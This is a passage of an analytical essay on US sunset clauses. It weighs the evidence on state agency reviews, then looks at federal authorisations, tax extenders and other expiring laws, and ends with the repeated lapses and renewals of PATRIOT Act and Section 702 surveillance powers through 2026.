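They had started with a different theory, that politicians threaten agencies to attract donations and favours from the industries that depend on them. To test it, they checked whether review committees were more partisan than the legislature and whether they included its leaders, as one might expect if the seats were valuable. Only one of the 25 states with enough information met both conditions. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a lobbyist can donate just as easily to a member of a balanced committee.

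The early surveys contain better evidence that reviews changed agencies. In a third of states, agencies got their operations in order before a review began. Nearly half of states reported that reviews had led them to require public members on licensing boards, and 29% had allowed more advertising and competitive bidding. Arizona's governor, Bruce Babbitt, claimed in 1980 that for every agency that ended, five were radically revised after a fight. Stephens's figures show about two changed agencies for each one that ended, and some of the changes were minor.

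An expiry date can bring change without ending anything, as it did with the Texas pharmacy board. Nobody expected the state to stop regulating pharmacists, and the board helped draft a new law. Because the renewal bill had to pass, a representative attached a measure on generic drugs that had failed for several years. An aide to a senator on the commission credited its passage mainly to the sunset process. Doctors resisted more, and the Texas Medical Association reportedly spent heavily to fight changes to the medical board.

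These cases do not show how much of the effect came from the expiry date and how much from the audit. An agency might fix its problems before any serious inspection, even without the threat of termination, and almost a fifth of states told Stephens that legislators thought automatic termination unnecessary for good oversight. North Carolina decided to keep some reviews without that threat, which could have provided a comparison, but it did so in the same year as the survey, too late for the survey to show the results.

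### Savings and economic growth

The Texas commission reports a return of $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985. An earlier Nevada study, cited by Baugus and Bose, estimated the Texas return at $27 per dollar over 27 years and Minnesota's at $42. These figures depend on forecasts of what a recommendation will save and the assumption that legislators would not have made the change anyway. Jonathan Waller compared state spending directly in a 2009 doctoral thesis, which Baugus and Bose also cite. He found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

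Quandt and Jones (2026) make a much larger claim in *An Iridescent Sunset*, which first appeared in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025. Their main estimate is that sunset laws raised output per person by $14,000 in 2022 dollars, or 59.8%. They used state data from the early 1960s to the early 2020s and difference-in-differences, which compares the change in output per person in states that adopted sunset laws with the change over the same years in states that had not.

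In a brief for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt estimates a smaller gain of about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption, and the gains taper off after about five years. The estimate shrinks further when the comparison leaves out states that lack a close match, and some groups of adopting states show losses. Quandt suggests that the first reviews cleared out a backlog of low-value agencies and that the process then became routine.

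Even the lower figure is hard to believe. A 27% gain over ten years would require about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, more than doubling the usual growth rate of US output per person. Most agencies survived their reviews, and closing boards for watchmakers and yacht brokers could not have raised growth that much.

The method assumes that, after adjustment for measured differences, the adopting states would have grown in line with the others without sunset laws. But 19 states adopted their laws in 1977, including Alaska, Texas and Oklahoma, which were in the middle of an oil boom. The trans-Alaska pipeline opened that year. If the adjustments miss even part of the boom, the estimated effect of sunset laws will include growth that came from oil.

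Quandt and Jones also used synthetic controls, which compare each state after its law with a weighted blend of other states that had followed a similar path before it. Only Tennessee gave a robust result, a gain of about $3,000 per person. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* dates Tennessee's law to 1991 and reports inconclusive results for New Hampshire and Utah, while Idaho's policy was too recent to judge fully. With only one clear success among a handful of states, the gain could easily reflect something else that happened in Tennessee.

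Tennessee's law is unusually strict. It applies to regulations as well as agencies, and a new rule expires within a year unless the legislature renews it. The Archbridge brief recommends a real threat of expiry and regular votes on renewal. The Archbridge and Cicero Institutes both favour sunset laws, and Quandt is Cicero's chief economist. The estimates therefore need careful checking, though the problems with their size don't depend on who produced them.

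*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a study of all fifty states in *Public Finance Review*, finds that sunset provisions reduce the amount of state regulation more than the other review procedures it compares. This more modest finding is much easier to believe than a large jump in output, because sunset laws act directly on regulation. But states whose voters dislike regulation may also be more likely to adopt strict sunset laws, and those states would probably have had fewer rules anyway.

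## What happens when US federal laws, budgets and tax breaks reach their expiry dates?

A state agency with a sunset date closes unless the legislature renews it, but most federal agencies are not subject to this rule. Congress more often puts the end date on an authorisation of appropriations, which guides the spending committees on how much to give a programme and for how long. Hundreds of these authorisations expire, and many of the programmes continue.

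The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, counts expired authorisations of appropriations every year. Its *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identified 1,447 that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. Congress had still appropriated $494 billion for 2026 under 512 of them.

| Fiscal year | Expired authorisations | Number linked to that year's funding | Funding |
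|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,108 | 428 | $510 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2025 | 1,326 | 457 | $500 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

The number of expired authorisations has grown by 31% since CBO's 2023 edition, while the funding linked to them has stayed close to $500 billion. Some of the 935 authorisations without a link to 2026 funding may still be funded. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* explains that CBO's analysts make a link only when the wording of the laws is clear enough, and that an agency may identify funding that CBO could not. Some of those programmes have probably ended, but the figures don't show how many.

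In the 2024 count, 49% of the authorisations had expired at least ten years earlier without being renewed, the earliest in 1980. Most of the money went to a few large programmes, with 24 laws accounting for $470 billion of the $516 billion.

### Why an expired authorisation has so little effect

An agency still exists after its authorisation expires, but it needs money to operate. An appropriation is itself a law, and Congress can pass one even if the authorisation has expired.

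House and Senate rules restrict members from considering money for a programme without a current authorisation. Each chamber enforces its own rules, so the legislators who want to fund a programme are also the ones who would have to enforce its expiry date. CBO notes that Congress has often suspended or waived the rules.

Congress does renew some authorisations on time. Authorisations due to expire during 2024 totalled $892 billion, most of it for defence, which Congress reauthorises annually. Because legislators will not let this "must-pass" defence bill fail, members also attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

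Expired authorisations are therefore poor evidence for either side of the debate over sunset clauses. Expiry looks common if all 1,447 expired authorisations are counted as lapses, but rare if the funded ones are counted as renewals. Expiry changed very little in law, so legislators had little reason to act.

### Tax breaks that keep coming back

When a tax break expires, taxpayers owe more unless Congress acts. Congress renews many temporary tax breaks in batches, and people in Washington call these breaks "extenders". *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic*, a 2014 article, counts over fifty such provisions that Congress had neither made permanent nor repealed. Michel's *Lame Duck and Beyond, Tax Extenders Are Still Bad Policy*, from December 2020, still described dozens coming up for review every year.

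Many extenders lapse and then return. Washington Research Council's *More on tax extenders and shakedowns* quotes a complaint that Congress often lets them expire so that it can revive them retroactively. Congress can do this because people claim tax breaks on returns they file after the year ends. A company that pays for research in March can still get a credit that Congress restores in December. But the company could not count on the credit in March, so it had less reason to do the research, even though the government loses the same revenue.

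The federal tax credit for research followed this pattern for more than thirty years. Congress created it in 1981 as a temporary measure and renewed it many times. Auerbach's *Red sails in the sunset* mentions it among the small provisions that came up for reconsideration in the 1990s, along with a credit for low-income housing. When the research credit lapsed, Congress usually renewed it retroactively, but it never restored the credit for July 1995 to June 1996. It made the credit permanent in December 2015.

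A list of current extenders can't show how often Congress renews tax breaks, because it leaves out those that Congress dropped and those it made permanent. For example, Congress let a tax credit for ethanol expire at the end of 2011, even though ethanol had strong support in farm states. Fuel companies had received 45 cents for each gallon of ethanol they blended into petrol. Losing the credit hurt ethanol producers less than it might have, because a separate law still required fuel companies to use ethanol.

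### The tax cuts of 2001, 2003 and 2017

Before 2001, most expiring tax provisions were fairly minor. Gale and Orszag (2003), in *Sunsets in the Tax Code*, call the 2001 tax cut a dramatic departure because it was a huge package due to end all at once in 2010. Congress cut taxes further in 2003, again with end dates. In December 2010 it extended most of the cuts for two years, and in January 2013 it made most of them permanent.

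The expiry date still mattered to people with high incomes. The 2013 law let the top rate of income tax rise from 35% to 39.6% for individuals with taxable income above $400,000 and couples above $450,000. Republicans controlled the House and had wanted to keep the lower rate. They could have blocked any increase if the cuts had been permanent, but because the cuts were expiring, taxes would have risen for nearly everyone without a new law, so Republicans had to bargain.

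Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency in 2025, and in July they passed a law making most of the expiring 2017 tax cuts for individuals permanent, several months before they were due to end. The same law created new temporary tax breaks, including deductions for tips and overtime pay that end after 2028.

The two episodes support the view that Congress rarely lets a broad tax cut expire. Millions of people notice when their taxes go up, and they know whom to blame. But the top rate went up in 2013 because one party wanted to raise it and the expiry date gave that party the stronger bargaining position.

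### Kysar's case against temporary laws

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that legislators gain from renewing tax breaks repeatedly instead of making them permanent. A company whose tax break ends next year has a reason to hire lobbyists, attend fundraisers and keep the relevant committee members happy, and it has the same reason again two years later. Economists call it rent extraction when legislators collect money or favours by threatening to take away something valuable. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, likewise argues that uncertainty about renewal lets legislators extract rents from lobbyists, and adds that many of these supposedly temporary provisions are really permanent.

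Vice's *On Top of Everything, the GOP Tax Bill Is a Giveaway* reports, for example, that Dave Camp, who chaired the House tax committee, collected 120 cheques before a hearing on which extenders to keep. The cheques came from the political funds of companies and trade associations with a stake in the result, and totalled more than $230,000, or about $1,900 each. General Electric, which also stood to lose from the end of an extender, gave another $16,000.

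The example fits Kysar's theory but doesn't prove it. Companies give money to the chair of a tax committee in most years, so a proper test would compare donations before an expiry date with donations at other times. The amounts are also small compared with the value of a large tax break.

Repeated deadlines might not raise the total that lobbies pay, because a company should be willing to pay more for a tax break that lasts twenty years than for one that lasts two. But a company's political fund can legally give a candidate only $5,000 per election, which makes it hard to pay for twenty years of benefits at once. Ten renewals allow the payments to be spread out, and they bring in money for whoever holds the seat at the time. Congress gave up this source of leverage when it made the research credit permanent, so rent extraction cannot be the only motive behind these votes.

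Kysar also disputes an argument that temporary laws make budgeting more honest. In theory, legislators who must keep renewing a law see costs that a permanent law's official estimate would leave out, because the estimate covers only ten years. Suppose a tax break costs $10 billion a year. If Congress makes it permanent, the estimate shows a cost of $100 billion, and no later estimate is needed. If Congress instead renews it every two years, legislators see another $20 billion each time, or $200 billion over two decades.

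Kysar replies that legislators can evade this discipline when they have a political reason to. The 2017 tax cuts support this claim. Legislators used end dates to lower the cuts' estimated cost in 2017. In 2025 Senate Republicans measured the cost of extending the cuts against a baseline that assumed they would continue, which made the extension appear to cost almost nothing. In *Tax Law and the Eroding Budget Process*, which discusses the 2017 cuts, Kysar observes that pressure to pass tax laws is increasingly affecting the budget process.

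She concludes that Congress should presume against temporary laws in most cases, partly because they also make it hard for people to plan. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find the argument compelling for tax but think she applies it too broadly. That seems right, because a tax break gives identifiable companies a calculable sum, and they will pay to keep it. Many other laws spread their benefits among people who have no lobbyist, so legislators can collect less from them by setting a deadline.

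### A law that both parties stopped wanting

The independent counsel law expired for good on 30 June 1999 because it had lost the support of both parties. Congress had passed it in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, so that prosecutors outside the president's control could investigate senior officials. Congress renewed the law in 1983 and 1987, let it lapse in December 1992, and revived it in 1994.

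By then each party had been through a long investigation of its own president's administration. Many Republicans had turned against the law during the inquiry into the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and many Democrats during Kenneth Starr's investigation of Bill Clinton. Starr himself told a Senate committee in 1999 that Congress should not renew it. Opponents could let the law expire without having to pass a repeal, which might have looked like an attempt to protect officials from scrutiny.

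The law continued to have effects after it expired. A transition clause let existing investigations continue, and the inquiry into Henry Cisneros, a former housing secretary, did not publish its final report until 2006. The Justice Department also issued regulations in 1999 allowing the attorney general to appoint a special counsel. A special counsel does similar work but has less independence, because the attorney general appoints them and can overrule their major decisions. In the night-flight example, this would be like Congress letting the ban lapse and officials replacing it with a weaker rule.

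### Health insurance credits that lapsed despite majority support

In 2021 Congress temporarily increased the tax credits that help people buy private health insurance under the 2010 Affordable Care Act (ACA). The original credit, which the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Premium Tax Credit and 2026 Exchange Premiums* (2025) dates to 2014, has no end date. If the increase expired, most recipients would therefore still get a smaller credit, while those with incomes above a limit would get none. Congress renewed the increase once, in 2022, and it was due to end on 31 December 2025.

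Democrats forced a 43-day government shutdown to try to keep the expiring ACA credits (Fortune, 2026). The shutdown ended after the Senate's Republican leader promised them a vote. In December they proposed a three-year extension, which received 51 votes, short of the 60 it needed to advance (News From The States). The credits then expired. On 8 January 2026 the House passed a three-year extension by 230 votes to 196, with 17 Republicans joining the Democrats (Michigan Public, *House votes to renew ACA subsidies*, 2026), but the Senate did not pass it.

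The larger credits would probably have survived if they had had no expiry date. Opponents would have needed to pass a law to cut them. They might have used the budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate, but 51 senators had just voted to advance an extension, and a majority of the House had voted for one too. Some of those members might still have accepted a cut as part of a larger bill.

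ABC13 Houston's *Millions drop Obamacare health coverage after subsidies expire and costs rise* (2026) reports that enrolment fell 13%, from 22.1 million in February 2025 to 19.2 million a year later. The federal health department suggested that a crackdown on fraudulent enrolment could explain the drop. Analysts at KFF, a health research organisation, blamed higher premiums, citing a survey of people who had left their plans. Both may have contributed, but enrolment totals alone don't show how much each did. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) also notes that changes in law and regulation had made it harder to qualify and enrol.

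The lapse may not be final. After the November 2026 elections, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, promised an early vote to restore the credits. In *Jeffries Promises a Fast ACA Subsidy Vote*, Phillips (2026) describes a single 64-year-old whose 2027 premium would fall from $19,803 to $5,950 if the credits were restored. The vote would come after the 15 December sign-up deadline, so she would have to choose a plan without knowing the result.

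### A cyber law that keeps lapsing and returning

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had a ten-year term and has lapsed twice, though few members of Congress seem to want it to end. Companies often learn about hacking attempts before the government does, but may fear lawsuits if they share what they know. The act protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share this information with the government or one another.

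| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Lapsed until 12 November, then renewed to 30 January |
| 30 January 2026 | Lapsed until 3 February, then renewed to 30 September |
| 30 September 2026 | Renewed in advance to 11 December |

Both lapses came during government shutdowns, as DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) describes. Congress had attached the renewals to spending bills, which normally helps a measure pass. When legislators could not agree on spending, the renewals failed too, and the cyber law lapsed. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that another stopgap funding bill set the current expiry date of 11 December 2026.

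Members of both parties support a longer renewal, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The amendment has little to do with hacking, but Paul can insist on it because other senators need the renewal. Kysar describes legislators using deadlines in a similar way to get concessions from lobbies.

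Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups have asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Only the House version includes one. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, so Paul will lose the chair in January, but the law expires before then.

The effects of the lapses seem to have been small so far. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange information about cyber threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining in. A permanent lapse could do more damage, because companies may have kept sharing only while they had good reason to expect Congress to restore the protections within weeks. The Congressional Research Service warns in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing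 Act of 2015* (2026) that without the act companies may be less willing to share, and that the market for some security services may collapse.

By early December 2026, the cyber act had been renewed on time at only one of the three expiry dates it had reached, but the law had survived. Counting expiry dates instead of laws therefore makes expiry look more common in this case, whereas it made expiry look rarer than it was in the earlier example of a one-year law.

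### A renewed law that a court disabled

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 included a temporary requirement, known as preclearance, that states and localities with a history of racial discrimination in voting get federal approval before changing their election rules. A formula in the act determined which places needed approval, based on whether they had used devices such as literacy tests and how many of their residents had registered or voted.

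Congress first set preclearance to last five years. It renewed the rule in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, each time before it expired. The last renewal, for 25 years, passed 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. On this record, preclearance looks like one of the most secure temporary measures in American law.

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the Voting Rights Act's coverage formula by five votes to four. Congress had updated the formula in 1970 and 1975, but in 1982 and 2006 it kept relying on elections from 1972 or earlier. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress could not justify treating states differently with forty-year-old facts. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that Congress had gathered extensive evidence of continuing discrimination before the 2006 vote, and that conditions had improved because of preclearance.

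The Court left in place the preclearance requirement, which is due to expire in 2031, but without the formula the requirement applies to almost nobody. Congress could pass a new formula but has not. In 2006, members agreed on a new expiry date partly because they avoided reopening the question of which states to cover. That kept the outdated formula in law, which gave the Court its grounds for striking it down.

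## Did US surveillance powers end on their expiry dates?

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made fourteen of them permanent. The other two expired in March 2020, and Congress has not restored them. A larger power, Section 702, lapsed on 12 June 2026. It let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications through US companies without a court order for each target. The agencies are still collecting these communications because a transition clause keeps earlier court approvals in force.

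Both powers come from amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). FISA generally requires the government to show a special court probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court works in secret and usually hears only from the government. Legislators voting on whether to renew a surveillance law may therefore know much less about how it works than they would about a tax break or a licensing board.

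### The PATRIOT Act's ten expiry dates

Two provisions, sections 206 and 215, stayed temporary. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who keeps changing phones. Section 215 let the government demand "any tangible thing" for an intelligence investigation, whereas the old law had covered only the records of transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. In 2004 Congress added a third temporary power with the same expiry dates. This "lone wolf" provision let the government watch foreigners suspected of terrorism without linking them to any group. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists most of the extensions.

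| Expiry date of sections 206 and 215 | What Congress did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended them to 3 February 2006 | Renewed unchanged |
| 3 February 2006 | Extended them to 10 March | Renewed unchanged |
| 10 March 2006 | Extended them to the end of 2009 with new safeguards, and made the other 14 provisions permanent | Renewed narrower |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended them to 28 February 2010 | Renewed unchanged |
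| 28 February 2010 | Extended them to 28 February 2011 | Renewed unchanged |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended them to 27 May 2011 | Renewed unchanged |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended them to 1 June 2015 | Renewed unchanged |
| 1 June 2015 | Restored them a day later, with new limits, to 15 December 2019 | Lapsed and revived, narrower |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended them to 15 March 2020 | Renewed unchanged |
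| 15 March 2020 | Did not renew them | Lapsed for good, so far |

Congress renewed the two provisions on time at eight of their ten expiry dates and revived them after a ninth, but neither is in force today. In 2019, a critic could still have said that they had survived every expiry date. They lasted more than 18 years, although Congress had first given them about four.

The fourteen permanent provisions were mostly less controversial. For example, one lets investigators share with intelligence officials what they learn from criminal wiretaps, and another lets a judge issue a search warrant for email stored anywhere in the country. The safeguards added in 2006 were modest. A senior FBI official had to approve any request for library, bookshop or medical records, and the government had to tell the court within ten days when a roving wiretap moved to a new phone.

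### The one-day lapse of 2015

In May 2006, two months after that renewal, the surveillance court secretly used section 215 to order phone companies to hand over records of their customers' calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and for how long, but not what they said. Congress extended section 215 four more times before the public learned of the programme in June 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave to journalists. The government had offered Congress classified briefing papers, but not every member saw them. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had interpreted the law, but secrecy rules stopped him from telling them what that interpretation was.

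By the spring of 2015 the House had passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which would end bulk collection and renew the expiring powers. The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew them unchanged. Rand Paul, who is now holding up the cyber law, wanted them to expire and used Senate procedure to delay a vote. The powers expired on 1 June, and the Senate passed the House bill on 2 June.

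The act left the phone records with the companies. The government could request only records connected to a specific term, such as a phone number. Congress also required the government to release or summarise the court's most significant opinions, and let the court hear from outside lawyers in important cases. A transition period allowed bulk collection to continue for about six months.

### Why the 2020 lapse lasted

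In 2020 the powers lapsed even though both chambers voted to renew them. The House passed a bill in March by 278 votes to 136. The Senate passed a version with stronger privacy protections in May, by 80 to 16, so the House had to vote again. House leaders called off that vote after Donald Trump threatened a veto. As with Florida's trucking rules, the powers ended because lawmakers never agreed on a text.

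Losing the powers may not have affected the agencies much. The NSA had stopped using its replacement phone records programme in 2019. Investigators had never relied on the lone wolf provision as of 2009, according to a Justice Department letter that Liu cites. The rules that section 215 and the roving wiretap provision had changed reverted to FISA as it stood on 25 October 2001, the day before the PATRIOT Act became law. The government can therefore still demand business records, but only the four kinds covered before that act, and it needs specific facts suggesting that the person the records concern is a foreign power or its agent.

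A transition clause also keeps the three powers in force for investigations that began before 15 March 2020 and for possible offences that took place before then. An agent with a long-running investigation could in principle still seek a section 215 order today. The clause matters less each year as old investigations close, so the powers have lapsed gradually.

### Section 702 and its forerunner

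Section 702 grew out of surveillance that President George W. Bush ordered after the 2001 attacks without going to the FISA court. Foreigners' emails and calls often pass through American companies, and the administration did not want to seek an individual order for each target. In August 2007 Congress authorised this kind of collection in the Protect America Act, which was to last 180 days. The act lapsed in February 2008 during a dispute over whether to shield phone companies from lawsuits for helping the earlier programme. In July Congress replaced it with the FISA Amendments Act, which contained both the shield and Section 702.

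Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets, limit their use of Americans' information and search what they collect. The court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The agencies then pick the targets themselves and direct companies to hand over the targets' communications. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

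| Expiry date | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2008 | Congress gave the Protect America Act 15 more days | Renewed unchanged |
| 16 February 2008 | The act lapsed, and Congress enacted Section 702 in July | Replaced by another law |
| 31 December 2012 | Congress extended Section 702 to the end of 2017 | Renewed unchanged |
| 31 December 2017 | A stopgap ran to 19 January 2018 | Renewed unchanged |
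| 19 January 2018 | Congress extended it to the end of 2023, with a new limit on FBI searches | Renewed narrower |
| 31 December 2023 | The annual defence bill carried it to 19 April 2024 | Renewed unchanged |
| 19 April 2024 | Congress extended it for two years, with larger changes | Renewed, wider in some ways and narrower in others |
| April 2026 | Stopgap legislation moved the date to 12 June | Renewed unchanged |
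| 12 June 2026 | Congress did not renew it | Lapsed on paper while its effects continued |

The 2024 renewal is hard to classify because Congress both expanded data collection and tightened the rules for searching the data. Congress required more kinds of companies to help, including many that merely have access to equipment carrying communications, but exempted homes, hotels and restaurants. It also let agencies collect information about the international drug trade and use the data to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States. But it barred the FBI from most searches intended only to find evidence of a crime and wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law. An amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

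### How Section 702 lapsed

In June 2026, a bipartisan group had enough support for a longer renewal of three years, according to Raw Story's *Republicans had the votes to save a critical law* (2026). Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democratic support collapsed. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that a procedural vote failed early on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining Democrats. Knox's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026) lists the seven, who included Rand Paul and Mike Lee, both long-standing critics of surveillance. House leaders planned a last-minute vote, but the deadline passed a week after the Senate vote without a renewal.

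The dispute that ended the law was at least partly about surveillance, unlike the spending disputes that twice ended the cyber act. *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a standoff over privacy that had lasted for months before Pulte's appointment. The director of national intelligence also helps write the certification, so a legislator who distrusted Pulte had a reason to doubt how the government would use the power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued similarly, in an article that Techdirt republished on 9 June, that the appointment showed why Congress should reform the law.

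### Why collection continued

The transition clause in the 2008 act keeps any order, authorisation or directive in effect until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said the court approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, three months before the lapse. The Brennan Center for Justice, one of the groups seeking reform, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

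The Congressional Research Service points out that companies remain bound by their orders even though Congress has let the law behind those orders lapse. The court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses, and the company keeps its protection from lawsuits.

The court decided much the same question in 2008. A company, later identified as Yahoo, was refusing to obey a directive when the Protect America Act lapsed, and the judge had to decide whether the court still had power over the case. Under the act's transition clause, existing directives would "remain in effect until their expiration", and the judge held that this preserved the court's power to enforce them. An appeals court upheld the ruling without discussing that point.

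After March 2027, the fallback rule is ordinary FISA. The government would generally need an individual order for each target, with a sworn statement of the facts supporting probable cause. Many current targets would not qualify, because Section 702 covers foreigners abroad who may have useful information without being agents of a foreign power. Officials would also need about 14 years to file applications for all of the 2025 targets, even at 100 every working day.

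On 6 June, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order filling the gap. Bush's programme is a weak precedent for this, because Congress has since restated that most electronic surveillance inside the United States may be carried out only under FISA or the criminal wiretap laws.

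### The attempt to restore it through the defence bill

In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA asked Congress to bring Section 702 back. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress begins in January. Congress also used an annual defence bill for the short extension of December 2023.

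The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, also want to renew Section 702 before January, even though their party will then control both chambers. Himes expects Congress to pass "a very different 702" if it waits until early 2027. Wyden is counting on that outcome, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

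The defence bill has been a less reliable way than usual to pass other measures. It passed the House in July by only four votes, 216 to 212, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a first step towards combining the defence bill with a farm bill and a stopgap to fund the government beyond 11 December. Thune said he was still negotiating and that a text could be ready that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

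As of 5 December, Congress had not restored Section 702, and nobody had announced a deal to put it in the combined bill. The White House wants such a deal, and its chief of staff, Stephen Miller, named the renewal as one of six year-end goals. In *Stephen Miller's GOP year-end agenda* (Trapnell, 2026), Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution predicted that members would quickly lose interest in the rest of the list once they had funded the government. The transition clause also makes delay easier, because collection continues over the winter whether or not they vote.

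### The cases for renewal and reform

The intelligence agencies argue that they cannot replace what Section 702 provides. In their November letter, the three officials warned that delay would endanger the lives of people in the United States and troops abroad. The government says that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, a classified intelligence summary, relies on information collected under Section 702. Section 702's targets are foreigners outside the country, whom the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches generally does not cover. Applying the probable cause rule to them would give them roughly the protection that FISA gives people inside the United States.

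Civil liberties groups object mainly to how agencies collect and search Americans' communications. When an American emails a target, the agencies collect that email too. The FBI can later search the database for the American's name and read the messages without a warrant, and the person is unlikely ever to find out. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The groups want officials to get a warrant or other court order before searching for an American's private communications. They also want Congress to stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

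Most of the dispute is therefore about searching the data, while much of the agencies' strongest evidence is about collecting it. The 60% figure is a good reason to keep collecting foreigners' communications, if the government has counted fairly, but it doesn't show how much intelligence would be lost if the FBI needed a warrant to search the data for Americans. Evidence of improper searches likewise supports a warrant rule better than it supports ending collection. Some groups would still rather have no law than a law without a warrant rule, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in June, perhaps because the threat of a lapse is their best means of getting that rule.

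Another of the agencies' arguments against warrants is that an FBI analyst may search for an American because foreign hackers or spies seem to be targeting that person, and there is no probable cause to suspect a victim of anything. Reformers reply that a warrant rule can make exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent to a search, as the 2024 amendment did. Most of the evidence on how often a warrant would come too late is classified.

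Both sides can also cite the number of searches. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The agencies can cite the fall of more than 90% since 2022 as evidence that internal controls work. Reformers can argue that it would now make a warrant rule practical, because courts would have far fewer searches to examine. The official report for 2025 says that searches "slightly increased" from the year before, although the rise was 34%.

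The two sides also disagree about procedure. Demand Progress and 26 other groups sent a letter asking congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, so that members could debate and vote on reforms openly (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Supporters of renewal can answer that Congress has debated the same warrant rule for years and that the House voted on it in 2024. But the membership of Congress is about to change, so that vote is a poor guide to what the new members want.

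### Did the dates bring reform or make the powers normal?

One view of this history is that repeated renewal made emergency powers seem normal. Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions permanent at the first serious review, and a 180-day law passed in 2007 led to a programme that is still running 19 years later. Renewal can also help the government defend a power in court. After Snowden's disclosures, the government argued that Congress had approved the bulk collection of phone records by extending section 215 in 2010 and 2011, and a judge on the surveillance court accepted this argument in 2013. An appeals court rejected it in 2015 when it ruled against the bulk collection, reasoning that Congress could not have approved something that many members and the public did not know about.

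The opposite view is that the dates forced Congress to reform powers it would otherwise have left alone. The USA FREEDOM Act is unusually good evidence for this, because the Senate voted on similar bills at different distances from the deadline. In November 2014, with more than six months left, a version got 58 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. On 23 May 2015 it got 57. On 2 June, a day after the powers expired, it passed by 67 to 32. The appeals court had ruled on 7 May, so the ruling alone cannot explain why ten more senators voted yes in June than in late May. Evidently some senators who wanted to keep bulk collection preferred the reform to no law at all.

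Expiry dates on a few provisions also gave Congress an occasion to reform permanent powers. National security letters, which the FBI uses to demand certain phone, internet and financial records without going to a judge, were never among the sixteen temporary provisions. But Congress used the 2006 renewal to let recipients challenge the letters in court, and the 2015 act to ban their use for collecting records in bulk.

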